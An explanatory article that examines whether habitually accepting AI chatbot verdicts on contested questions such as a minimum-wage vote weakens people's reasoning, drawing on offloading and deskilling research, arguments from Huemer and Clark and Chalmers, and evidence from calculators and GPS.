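# Does relying on AI verdicts erode people's ability to reason through contested questions?

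## What counts as reasoning through a contested question, and as losing the ability

People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude many questions that have no settled answer, including whether a politician's claim is true, whether a policy is wise, and whether somebody acted wrongly. The chatbots often give a conclusion anyway. Psychologists, educators and philosophers disagree about what happens to people who habitually accept these conclusions. Some expect these people's reasoning to weaken from disuse. Others point out that people have always taken opinions from experts, newspapers and friends, and have kept thinking.

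A voter whose state is about to vote on raising the minimum wage asks a chatbot whether it should rise. The chatbot replies that a gradual increase would do more good than harm, and she votes accordingly. She may well have voted as she would have after a week of reading, but it is uncertain whether she could still do that work herself, on this question or the next one.

### Contested questions and AI verdicts

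A contested question is one on which informed people disagree and which no agreed procedure settles. Whether to raise a state's minimum wage is contested in this sense, unlike what the minimum wage is today, which anyone can look up. People disagree about facts, such as how many jobs a given increase would eliminate and whether prices would rise as well, and better data could at least narrow those disputes. They also disagree about whether higher pay for many people is worth the loss of work for a few, which is a dispute about values, so two people who accept the same forecasts can still vote differently.

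People can easily overlook the role of values in a contested question. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults, 76% said they rely on facts more than on their values when thinking about the economy, compared with 49% for abortion. These are self-reports and may not reflect how people actually think. But a voter who thinks the minimum wage is a purely factual question has an obvious reason to hand it to an AI that has more facts than she does, and she then hands over the value judgment too.

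An AI verdict is a conclusion that an AI system gives on a question, as distinct from information, arguments or hints. The chatbot could instead have listed the main employment studies, set out the best case on each side, or asked her whom she most wanted a rise to help. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) built this contrast into an experimental fact-checking system. One version gives the user a finished verdict with supporting evidence, while the other leads the user through the evidence and withholds the verdict. Such comparisons matter because, when a person reasons worse after using a chatbot, the cause might be the verdict in particular or having any help at all.

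### The abilities involved

To work the question out herself, the voter would first have to find the relevant considerations, such as the effects on pay, jobs, prices, small shops and teenagers looking for a first job. She would have to judge sources, since the restaurant owners' association and the union will each offer a study. She would then have to weigh the evidence, which is harder than collecting it. Churina and colleagues cite earlier findings that people struggle to tell which evidence is diagnostic (meaning it would look different if the claim were false) even when they have it, and that asking people to search online about a false claim can increase their belief in it. She would also need to state the other side's case in a form its supporters would accept, at least to check whether her own view holds up against it.

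Her confidence, too, should match her evidence. This is part of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for medical training, follows the psychologist John Flavell in dividing metacognition into knowledge (what I and the tool are each good at), monitoring (whether I am following this right now) and control (what I do if I am not). People are bad at metacognition even without AI. The proposal cites a 2019 study by Cleary and colleagues in which 95 to 98% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated their own performance with simulated patients. So a finding that chatbot users are overconfident counts against chatbots only if similar people without a chatbot are less overconfident.

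Finally, she would have to persist. The research on minimum wages is long and quarrelsome, and she can stop reading whenever she likes.

People who have all of these abilities will still vote differently, which makes the abilities hard to test. Researchers can check whether someone spots a false employment statistic, count the considerations in an essay, or ask opponents whether the essay treats them fairly, but they cannot mark the vote itself right or wrong. Much of the available evidence therefore comes from tasks with known answers, such as solving fraction problems, making diagnoses, and judging news claims that fact-checkers have already settled. This evidence applies to contested questions only as far as those tasks draw on the same abilities.

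### Cognitive offloading

The voter's question to the chatbot is a case of cognitive offloading, the use of an external aid to reduce the mental work a task demands. The standard definition, from Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), is a little wider. It covers any physical action that reduces a task's mental demands, so tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture counts as well as setting a phone reminder.

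Older aids mostly took over one function each. People used notebooks to remember, calculators to do arithmetic and maps to find their way. Chatbots can also take over summarising, analysing and deciding. Risko told TIME (2026) that offloading is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours."

How much a person offloads varies a great deal. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a short review of the evidence, describes a student with a maths problem who might submit the AI's answer unread, read through its solution first, also ask for an explanation, or ask only for a suggestion about how to start. The voter had the same options and chose the one that offloads the most. Writers on the subject have two terms for what she did. Belief offloading is letting an AI form a belief that then guides one's reasoning and action, and cognitive surrender is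 adopting its answer with little or no scrutiny.

Offloading is a behaviour, and people can offload a task without losing the ability to do it. For example, most people who offload arithmetic every day can still add.

### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and leaving it unused

Suppose the voter has argued about politics for thirty years and now stops because the chatbot does it for her. If her reasoning gets worse from lack of practice, that is deskilling, the loss of a skill a person already had. Her sixteen-year-old son has put every political question to a chatbot since he first took an interest, so he may never acquire the skill. Medical educators call this never-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing it alongside deskilling and mis-skilling, in which a person learns a faulty version of the skill from faulty AI output. For example,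 the son might learn from a careless chatbot that counting the studies on each side settles an empirical dispute.

Writers on AI safety use these terms more loosely. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, discuss deskilling together with the atrophy of critical thinking in general. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found no work on deskilling. Most of what researchers know about deskilling comes from psychology, education and medicine.

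A less alarming possibility is that the voter can reason as well as ever but doesn't bother. Researchers have trouble distinguishing this from a loss of ability in experiments. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports one attempt, in which participants solved fraction problems and could skip any of them. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treat a skip as a decision not to engage, independent of ability. But ability probably still affects skipping, since someone who expects to fail has more reason to skip. Recording skips is still better than using a test score alone, which doesn't distinguish people who can't solve a problem from those who won't try.

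The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The son needs teaching, and his mother needs practice if she has lost the skill. If she has only stopped using it, a question she cares about may be enough to get her reasoning again.

Cash and colleagues separate skills, which people learn for particular tasks and keep up by practice, from basic cognitive abilities such as working memory and selective attention. They expect offloading to harm the skills that people offload but doubt that it does much to the basic abilities. Their main reason is that decades of research on "brain training" show people improving at the trained task and at little else, which suggests that the basic abilities are hard to strengthen or weaken. They leave open whether offloading over many years, or from early childhood, would have a different effect. On this account, offloading is more likely to harm the voter's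 learned skills, such as judging a study or restating an opponent's case, than her memory or attention.

### Four measurements

Reports that AI makes people "better" or "worse" at something often run together four different measurements.

| Measurement | What the voter would do | What a good score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with AI | Write a case for or against the rise with the chatbot open | She and the chatbot together do the task well |
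| Unaided performance minutes later | Write again just after losing the chatbot | She can still do the task alone, today |
| Unaided performance weeks later | Write again after a gap | What she learned or kept has lasted |
| Performance on new problems | Write, unaided, about rent control, which she never raised with the chatbot | Her ability carries over to other questions (transfer) |

AI can improve people's performance while they use it and worsen their performance afterwards without it. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school students in Turkey an unrestricted chatbot for maths practice. Those students scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on the exam that followed, which they took without the chatbot. The practice scores alone would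 have suggested that the chatbot helped them learn.

Even a test given after a long delay may not measure reasoning. Dolan also describes a trial by André Barcaui in which college students who had researched a topic with a chatbot remembered less of it 45 days later than students who had studied in the usual way. This is a lasting effect on memory of a topic, but someone can forget many facts about the minimum wage and still be able to reason about it.

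Testing people again on the same claims makes it hard to tell whether their reasoning has changed. People tend to rate a statement as more accurate when they have met it before, whether or not it is true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. If the voter rejects a false claim about job losses in March and accepts it in April, her reasoning may have worsened, or the claim may simply have become familiar. If she rejects it both times, she may only be remembering the verdict. Churina and colleagues therefore tested their participants ten days later, without the system, on some claims they had already seen and some that nobody in the experiment had seen. Only performance on the unseen claims is evidence of whether people had learned to check facts for themselves.

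### What each kind of study can show

In a survey reported by Dolan, Michael Gerlich found a strong negative correlation between frequent use of AI tools and critical thinking scores. Heavy use may have lowered the scores, but it is equally plausible that people who dislike effortful thinking use AI more often, or that age or education influences both. A single survey cannot establish which explanation is correct.

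A randomised trial can show whether AI use causes a difference in performance, because chance decides who gets the AI. In the fractions experiment, 354 people took part. One group had an assistant running GPT-5 in a sidebar for twelve problems and then lost it without warning, while the other worked alone throughout. Both groups then attempted the same three problems without help. A gap between the groups on those three problems is an effect of the AI, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the AI group got worse. The people working alone had just practised on twelve problems, so the gap could mean that the AI group failed to gain from practice. To show deskilling in the strict sense, researchers also have to test people before they start. A trial that ends within the hour also can't distinguish a lasting change from the effect of annoyance at losing a tool partway through.

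Trials with a follow-up test address that last worry, though some participants drop out before it. The trial of Althea had 961 participants and tested them at the start, straight after the session and ten days later. It had two comparison groups, one that read unrelated news and one that searched the web for itself with only some guidance on procedure. Comparing the AI users with the news readers shows whether the AI helped at all, and comparing them with the searchers shows whether it helped more than doing the work oneself. A critic of AI verdicts and a defender could each cite the comparison that suits them. The comparison with the searchers is weaker because the researchers added that group in a second phase, after they had randomised people among the other conditions.

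Trials often state the size of a difference as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. Churina and colleagues report that their AI-assisted groups outscored the news readers by a d of about 1.0 immediately after the session. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI groups did better than about 84% of the news readers. That is a large effect by most standards, but it is an effect on accuracy at the point of use.

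A before-and-after study follows the same people through a change, so it can detect deskilling in professionals as they work, outside a laboratory. The best-known example concerns endoscopists, doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous. According to Cash and colleagues, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before an AI detection tool arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the following three months. That fall of about a fifth is alarming if the tool caused it, but the study had no control group of similar doctors who never got the tool. The later patients may have been healthier, or the doctors busier, in which case a control group would have shown the same fall. Cash and colleagues therefore conclude only that the tool "may have led to skill decay."

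### How many people ask chatbots for verdicts

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 49% said they use chatbots and 24% said they use them daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently, 33% said they had ever used one. The most common use is searching for information (42% of all adults), while 13% use chatbots to get news. The Reuters Institute found in *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) that weekly use of AI for getting information rose from 11% to 24% across six countries in a year.

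Estimates of how many people check claims with chatbots depend heavily on the wording of the question. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults, 24% said they use chatbots to fact-check things they have seen or heard, while 56% said they never use them to inform themselves about politics. When AP-NORC asked where people go first to check news about the midterm elections, only 4% named a chatbot, while 37% named an internet search. Both results can be true, since many people may consult a chatbot now and then without starting there. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week, and that a third of those users, or roughly 3% of all people, ask them to assess how reliable a source is.

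People probably encounter AI answers more than these numbers indicate, because a search now often produces one. Six in ten US adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Google withholds its summaries from some searches for breaking news but shows them for background questions, such as the merits of a minimum wage.

People say they are wary of relying on AI. Only 9% told AP-NORC they would be very or extremely likely to consider information factual because an AI had verified it, and 63% told Verasight they would be uncomfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. But people may not act on a machine's answers in the way they say they would. None of these polls asked how often anyone adopts a chatbot's conclusion on a contested question, and nobody has yet counted people like the voter.

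## Three views on relying on AI verdicts

Psychologists and philosophers draw three conclusions about cases like the voter's. Some expect her reasoning to weaken because she has stopped practising it. Others compare her to a patient who takes a doctor's word, and think she has lost nothing important. A third group, mostly psychologists, says the outcome depends on which parts of the work she hands over. Few studies have tested these views on contested questions, so each rests mainly on an argument. Writing out the premises makes it easier to see what evidence would count against them.

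### Reliance erodes reasoning

The case for erosion runs as follows.

1. People keep the skills they need for contested questions, such as judging sources and weighing evidence, by practising them.
2. A person who adopts an AI verdict skips that practice on the question at hand.
3. People who adopt AI verdicts habitually do not make up the missed practice elsewhere.
4. Their conclusions still look good to them, so they notice no loss and have no reason to change.
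5. Therefore habitual reliance on AI verdicts weakens people's ability to reason through contested questions, and they tend to carry on relying.

Even researchers who reject the most pessimistic forecasts accept premise 1. Cash and colleagues write that handing practice over to AI will "almost certainly" compromise the learning of a skill, and that people need to keep practising a skill to guard against forgetting it.

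Premise 4 is especially plausible for contested questions. A student who lets a chatbot do her algebra finds out in the exam that she hasn't learned it, but nobody grades a voter's reasoning. The voter can also repeat the chatbot's reasons to her friends and sound well informed. Chalkidis and Søgaard think this invisibility helps to explain why AI developers neglect the problem. Violent text is visible in a chatbot's output, whereas harm to someone's thinking may show only across many conversations and is hard to identify early. Brooke Macnamara, who co-wrote the Cash review, raised the same worry in the title of a 2024 paper, which asks whether AI assistance speeds up skill decay "without performers' awareness."

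Premise 3 is the weakest, and people who make the argument rarely state it. The voter still has to reason when she disputes a bill, sits on a school committee or argues with her brother about the minimum wage. If that gives her enough practice, relying on a verdict for one ballot measure will do little harm to her reasoning. The premise is more believable for someone who also asks the chatbot about those other matters. Some philosophers make a parallel argument about moral judgment, which they call moral deskilling.

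### Belief offloading

"Reliance" covers everything from glancing at a chatbot's answer to building one's politics on it. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, try to say where the more serious cases begin. Someone who stores a phone number in a device has offloaded a piece of information. A belief is more than that, because its holder reasons from it, acts on it and can be asked to defend it. They count an interaction as belief offloading when it meets three conditions:

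- **Uptake.** The person comes to hold the belief at least partly because of how the AI presented or recommended it.
- **Formation.** The person then reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- **Integration.** The belief lasts, and continues to guide the person's thinking and behaviour in other situations.

In one of their examples, someone asks a chatbot for help wording a message to a romantic partner about the partner's behaviour. If the chatbot only supplies the wording, the user has offloaded some writing. But suppose it also remarks that the partner was inconsiderate. The user comes to believe that the partner doesn't respect them (uptake), starts an argument because of that belief (formation), and bases later decisions about the relationship on it (integration). The user never asked whether the partner had behaved badly, so a person can offload a belief without meaning to.

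Guingrich and colleagues contrast this with delegation, in which a person has the AI do research but keeps the decision. If the voter had asked for the best arguments on each side and then made up her own mind, she would have been delegating. They also describe how one offloaded belief can lead to many more. A person who lets a chatbot decide which news sources are trustworthy may then accept whatever those sources report, without consulting the chatbot again.

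The paper is conceptual and contains no data. Its three conditions concern where a belief came from and what effects it has, not whether its holder can still reason. A voter who spent an evening challenging the chatbot's case, found it convincing and has voted accordingly ever since would meet all three. Guingrich and colleagues call this "assisted" belief offloading, as opposed to the "automated" kind, in which the user accepts a settled conclusion without questioning it. Only the automated kind clearly means that the user misses the practice that premise 2 is about. Their general definition covers people and institutions as well as AI, so a voter who took her view of the minimum wage from her union would also have offloaded a belief. Belief offloading is therefore a useful name for what the voter did, but it isn't evidence that her reasoning will suffer.

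### The feedback loop

Relying on AI verdicts might also lead people to rely on them more. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people decide whether to offload by comparing the expected benefit with the effort of using the aid, and their confidence in their own ability also affects the decision. Suppose the voter accepts a verdict this year and gets no practice at reading the employment studies. Next year, she finds them slower and more tiring to read, and she trusts her own judgment of them less. Asking the chatbot is as easy as before, so she asks it sooner, practises less, and finds the studies even harder the year after.

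In *The Cognitive Divergence*, Eliav (2026) hypothesizes a "delegation feedback loop". As AI improves, people hand over easier and easier tasks, such as having a chatbot write a two-sentence reply declining a meeting, which a professional could have written in about thirty seconds. The lost practice weakens their abilities, which makes them more likely to delegate again. His evidence for the loop is thin. His main long-run measurements are of how long office workers stay on one screen before switching. That time fell from about 150 seconds in 2004 to 47 seconds by 2016, then levelled off until the series ended in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. He attributes a later decline partly to AI, but that decline is an extrapolation.

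People might also come to find thinking more burdensome without losing any skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* suggests that AI conditions people to expect immediate answers. If so, the employment studies are no harder for the voter than before, but an afternoon spent on them seems long compared with a four-second reply. A loop driven by impatience might be easier to reverse than one driven by lost skill, since she would only have to get used to slow work again.

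In either version, the voter's reliance on AI might level off at a point she finds comfortable, or a bad answer might lead her to rely on it less. A mathematical model can at least show how the outcome depends on the strength of each step.

### A model of the loop

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, follow two quantities over a person's adult life. X is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason in unfamiliar situations, and Y is crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. Both use the IQ scale, on which 100 is average. Without AI, with their numbers rounded, the yearly rates of change are:

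- change in X = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y
- change in Y = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161X

The minus terms make each ability fade in proportion to its size. The last term in each line links the two abilities, since knowledge supports reasoning and reasoning helps people gain knowledge. Gains and losses balance when X is about 88 and Y is about 105. Jolakoski and colleagues chose these values to resemble a typical sixty-year-old who had scored 100 on both at twenty.

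In the model, AI changes the four multipliers of X and Y. Each change equals a maximum the researchers choose, multiplied by R⁴/(R⁴ + 1), where R is the AI's ability divided by the person's. This fraction is close to zero when the AI is much weaker than the person, one half when they are equal, and close to one when the AI is much stronger. The researchers use a frontier model's benchmark scores to estimate R at 0.54, which gives AI about 8% of its maximum effect. Better models would raise R. A decline in the person's own ability would also raise it, which creates a feedback loop in the model.

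Suppose AI makes fluid reasoning fade faster but also helps people turn their reasoning into knowledge. If the harm, at its maximum, is half the size of the original fading term, the outcome depends on the size of the benefit:

| Maximum benefit, as a share of the original reasoning-to-knowledge term | Change in reasoning | Change in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| 70% | −2.1 | +3.4 |
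| 120% | +2.3 | +12.2 |

In general, both abilities end up lower when the proportional benefit is smaller than the proportional harm, and both end up higher when the benefit is more than about 1.9 times the harm. Between those two points, people know more but reason worse.

The model also has a tipping point if AI instead weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge. Beyond a certain level of AI capability, the two abilities no longer settle at a stable level and fall away from the starting point. This happens only if AI's maximum effect is at least 1.23 times the original contribution, which is more than enough to cancel it.

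This is a model and contains no data on what AI does to people. Jolakoski and colleagues chose the AI effects and varied them, because nobody has measured them over years of use. X and Y are also much broader abilities than judging a minimum-wage study, and the equations have no term for how tiring thinking feels. The model does show that a loop between people and AI can end in loss, gain or a mixture, depending on numbers that nobody has yet. Describing a plausible loop is therefore not enough to show that reasoning will erode.

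### Reliance is ordinary division of labour

A defender of the voter could argue like this.

1. People have always reasoned with the help of tools and other people, so a person's ability properly includes the help she can count on.
2. On many disputed matters, an ordinary person who assesses the evidence herself is less likely to be right than one who adopts the conclusion of a more reliable source.
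3. An AI can be such a source, or can report what such sources conclude.
4. Therefore relying on an AI verdict need not be a loss of reasoning ability, and it often gives people better beliefs.

Premise 1 comes from *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which argues that when something outside the head does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the person's thinking. One example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often press a button to rotate a shape and see whether it fits, which takes about 300 milliseconds, whereas rotating it in the mind takes about 1,000. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to count only the mental rotation as thought.

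Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she searched her memory.

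If Clark and Chalmers are right, tests of unaided performance should be interpreted differently. They note that a person does worse after losing the external part of such a system, just as they would after losing part of the brain. A low score without the chatbot would then show how much the person had relied on it, and they might still reason as well as ever with it. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* applies the idea to chatbots and places them in a line of thinking tools that began with notches in bone, though its subtitle adds that "there's still reason to worry."

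The comparison fits some uses of chatbots better than others. Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself, after learning the information, whereas the voter received a conclusion she had never held. Clark and Chalmers also describe a two-way interaction in which the person does some of the operations and the tool does others. Someone who questions a chatbot about the employment studies for an hour is doing something like that, but someone who reads one sentence and votes does hardly any of the operations. Even if the voter and her chatbot form a single thinking system, that system may reason well or badly.

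The sharpest defence of Premise 2 is the philosopher Michael Huemer's *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), written long before chatbots. Huemer asks how an ordinary person should form a belief about a publicly debated issue if she wants only to be right and to avoid being wrong. He compares three strategies. Under "credulity", she finds out what most experts think and adopts it. Under "skepticism", she suspends judgment at once. Under "critical thinking", she gathers the arguments from all sides and assesses them on their merits, regardless of who endorses them.

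Huemer argues that an ordinary person never does best by thinking a question through for herself, rather than accepting the experts' view or suspending judgment. He compares the choice to picking a measuring device. Nobody would choose a device that is right 60% of the time over one that is right 80% of the time, even if the worse device were their own eyes. When the experts agree, she gains nothing by reasoning her way to their conclusion instead of accepting it, and if she reaches a different one, she is probably wrong. When they disagree, people who know more than she does have failed to settle the question, so she has little reason to trust her own answer and would do better to suspend judgment.

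Huemer also poses a puzzle for teachers, in which a student who has passed a critical thinking course tells his professor that he has studied a difficult question in ethics and reached a conclusion. The professor would not adopt the conclusion on that basis. Huemer asks why the student should be convinced by his own method if it isn't reliable enough to convince the professor.

Huemer objects to the compromise of consulting the experts and also looking at the evidence. He argues that one amateur's impression deserves very little weight beside those of many experts, and that people tend to give their own impressions too much. He allows exceptions, such as private decisions that no expert has discussed, and issues on which the experts are more biased than ordinary people.

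This argument gives only limited support to relying on AI verdicts. Huemer recommends suspending judgment when informed people disagree, as they do on contested questions, and that rules out accepting anyone's verdict. His reasoning supports asking a chatbot whether economists agree about the minimum wage, and accepting their view if they do, but not asking it whether the wage should rise. His reasoning also doesn't settle what the voter should do on election day, when she has to vote one way or the other or stay at home.

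An AI that has read more of the evidence than any of the divided experts could well judge the factual parts of such questions better than they do. But people can call a measuring device 80% accurate only because they have checked it against known answers, and no such answers exist for whether more pay for many people justifies fewer jobs for some.

Huemer also says that even if critical thinking led to more knowledge later, this would not make it the rational way to settle a question now. His argument is therefore compatible with the erosion argument, because a person who always defers could hold more accurate beliefs this year and still be a worse reasoner in ten years.

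### The effect depends on what people hand over

Cash and colleagues give the clearest statement of the position in between.

1. People acquire and keep skills through practice, while basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory, change little with practice.
2. So offloading mainly harms the skills whose practice it removes.
3. Different ways of using AI remove different amounts of practice.
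4. Therefore the effect on a person's reasoning depends on what she hands over and what she continues to do herself.

They support the second half of premise 1 mainly with research on brain training. When training does help, they add, people seem to use their existing mental capacity more efficiently rather than gain much more of it. But they also mention that schooling is an awkward exception, since it appears to go with modest changes in basic abilities. Much of schooling is practice that students can now offload, so the voter's sixteen-year-old son may have more at stake than she does.

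For premise 3 they return to the mathematics experiment in Turkey. A third group of students had used an AI tutor that probed their knowledge and tried to fill the gaps without giving answers, and these students did no worse on the exam than students who had never had AI. The review also describes an experiment by Melumad and Yun in which people learned about a topic through either a Google search or an AI, then wrote advice for a friend unaided. Those who had used AI spent less time learning and learned less, and their advice was shorter and rated less helpful. Melumad and Yun think this happened because people using Google had to open links and combine the sources themselves, while the AI did this for its users. So the voter would miss some useful practice even if she asked only for a neutral summary.

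Accepting a verdict replaces much more of a voter's reasoning than reading a summary does. The voter skips finding the considerations, judging the sources, weighing the evidence and stating the other side's case. Cash and colleagues should therefore expect habitual use of bare verdicts to harm those skills, much as defenders of the erosion argument do. Unlike those defenders, they think the harm will probably be limited to the skills people hand over to AI, and that people can avoid it by using AI in other ways.

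But reasoning through contested questions may not fit either of the review's categories. Skills, such as flying aeroplanes, are learned and specific, while basic abilities, such as attention, are general and hard to train. Weighing evidence is learned, but people use it on nearly every subject. The review doesn't discuss this case, although much of the dispute depends on it.

### Calculators, doctors and the skill of checking

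The practice argument seems too broad. People who use calculators get little practice at long division, and patients who see doctors get none at diagnosis, yet few people want to give up either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites calculators and writing as aids that do not seem to have damaged human thinking, although Plato condemned writing on much the same grounds. It leaves open whether generative AI will be different.

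The harm predicted from calculators may never have happened. Most patients cannot diagnose themselves, but they are better off relying on doctors, who can. A defender of the erosion argument therefore has to explain why losing the ability to reason through contested questions would be worse than never learning to diagnose.

The best explanation is that people use general reasoning to check every other source. Someone who mistypes 19 times 21 into a calculator and gets 4,000 will notice the mistake if she can estimate. A patient uses her judgment to choose a doctor, to notice that two doctors disagree and to ask why a treatment isn't working. Vaidya (2013), in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, makes a similar point against Huemer, arguing that following the experts takes critical thinking because a person has to identify them, consult several sources and work out what the majority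 thinks. A chatbot can now do that work, which leaves the user to decide only whether to trust the chatbot. If she can no longer reason well, she will decide badly and won't know when to stop trusting it.

Even with this reply, the erosion argument holds only if the skill is general and people stop using it almost everywhere. If the skill is general enough to check every source, the voter uses it every day at work and at home, so she loses little practice by accepting AI verdicts on politics. If it is specific to politics, she could lose it and still be able to judge her doctor.

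Calculators never made it possible to ask for a verdict on everything, because they only do arithmetic. Chatbots might, since people can ask them about the doctor, the bill and the ballot. The comparison with calculators and doctors is therefore a good objection to alarm over an occasional AI verdict, but a much weaker one to the worry about someone who asks for a verdict on everything.

### Where the views part

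Part of the disagreement is about facts. One factual question is what people would have done without the AI. If the voter would otherwise have spent a week reading, she lost a week of practice by using the chatbot, but if she would have copied a newspaper's endorsement, she lost almost none. Another is how people treat the verdicts, since someone who argues with an answer is still practising. Researchers also disagree about how far reasoning skills carry over from one subject to another, and they don't know how quickly a person who has stopped reasoning can start again. Huemer's argument supports relying on AI verdicts only where the AI is more reliable than its user. Researchers can test this for disputed factual claims, but not for the value judgments that come with them.

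Better data would not settle every disagreement. Clark and Chalmers would ask what the voter can do with the tools she normally has, while someone who fears erosion asks what she can do alone. Researchers can measure both, but people have to decide which matters more. That may depend on the situation. Her unaided ability matters little if the chatbot is always available and honest, but it matters a great deal if the chatbot's owner changes how it answers or if she needs to judge whether it has misled her.

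They also disagree about what reasoning is for. Huemer judges it by how often it produces true beliefs. Vaidya thinks this standard is incomplete because public debate aims at rational assent, which people reach by deliberating freely about what to believe and do. In his view, each citizen therefore has to do at least some of the thinking. Guingrich and colleagues have a related concern about epistemic agency, the ability to hold beliefs for reasons one recognises as one's own. If they and Vaidya are right, the voter has lost something even if the chatbot's answer was correct and her reasoning is as good as before.

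## What calculators, satellite navigation, search engines and automation did to skills

Chatbots are too new for anyone to know what decades of asking them for verdicts would do. But people began using machines for other mental work long ago, and researchers have measured some of the effects. Their studies bear on whether people lose a skill when a machine takes it over, and whether any loss extends to other skills.

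### Calculators

There is far more evidence on calculators than on the other technologies. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies of school pupils in a 1986 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones), and Aimee Ellington pooled 54 more in 2003. The *Maths Evidence Review*, produced for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, compares their results. The figures below are on the same scale as Cohen's d. Positive numbers mean that pupils taught with calculators did better than those taught without them.

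| What the studies measured | Hembree and Dessart (1986) | Ellington (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, tested without calculators | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, tested with calculators | +0.64 | +0.32 |
| Problem solving | +0.20 | +0.22 |
| Attitudes to mathematics | +0.19 | +0.20 |

Pupils who had learned with calculators did better than other pupils when they could use one, and about as well when they had to calculate unaided. The students in Turkey who practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot also did better while they had it, but then did worse in the exam.

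Hembree and Dessart found one clear exception in Grade 4, when children are nine or ten. Calculators harmed these pupils' unaided calculation, with an effect size of −0.15 across seven studies. The average calculator user in that grade would have outscored about 44% of pupils who didn't use one, compared with 50% if calculators had made no difference. Low-attaining pupils also did slightly worse with calculators, but that result could easily be due to chance.

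Later evidence also suggests that age matters. EEF describes an analysis of an international maths test in which ten-year-olds did worse in countries that let pupils use calculators freely than in countries that restricted or banned them. Fourteen-year-olds did better in the unrestricted countries than in countries with a ban. This is weak evidence by itself, because countries differ in many other ways, but it fits the Grade 4 result. A smaller study of multiplication fits it too. Its co-author Bethany Rittle-Johnson concluded, in Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008), that children should first learn to work out answers themselves and can then safely use calculators, even for basic multiplication facts.

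How teachers use calculators matters too. In an English project called Calculator-Aware Number, primary schools gave children calculators throughout, but also taught them mental methods and expected them to decide when to use a calculator. In a follow-up, Kenneth Ruthven found that these children understood arithmetic better and were more fluent at it than children from ordinary schools. They also used calculators less, despite years of easy access, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the feedback loop.

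These results are reassuring but narrow. Most of the studies in Ellington's meta-analysis tested pupils as soon as the teaching ended, and too few tested them later or on other subjects to support a conclusion about either. The pupils were also still learning arithmetic, so the results are weak evidence about adults who learned long division and then didn't use it for thirty years. Finally, the studies compared maths lessons with calculators to maths lessons without them, and nobody tested giving children calculators instead of lessons.

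### Satellite navigation

A driver who follows spoken directions does not have to notice where she is. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) asked whether years of doing this make people worse at finding their way without GPS. They tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, and estimated each driver's hours of GPS use from detailed interviews.

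One of their tests was a virtual maze with twelve paths leading from a central platform and surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and pyramids. Participants saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. They could learn where the object was relative to the landmarks, or learn a habit, such as going left on seeing the pyramids. The researchers then paired the paths differently without moving the objects. People who had learned locations could still find the objects, but those who had learned habits tended to turn the wrong way. GPS instructions resemble these habits because they link a turn to a place without describing the layout.

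Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS did a little worse on the first trial with the new pairs. In a second maze, they noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps afterwards. The correlations were all between −0.20 and −0.26, so GPS use accounted for roughly 4 to 7% of the differences between drivers on each measure. Heavy users took about as many trials as the others to learn either maze.

Even these small correlations need some caution. Dahmani and Bohbot compared three measures of GPS habits with eleven measures of navigation, and nine of the 33 correlations were statistically significant. All nine pointed towards harm, which is unlikely to be chance alone. But the researchers used one-tailed intervals, which make it easier for a result in the expected direction to count as significant.

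About three years later, the researchers invited everyone back for an unplanned follow-up, and 13 people came. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to have declined more at drawing maps, with a correlation of −0.52. This follow-up is the source of the frequent claim that GPS damages people's sense of direction over time, but 13 people are too few to establish that. The plausible range for the map-drawing correlation ran from −0.79 to −0.21, and 15 of the 22 correlations in the follow-up were not significant.

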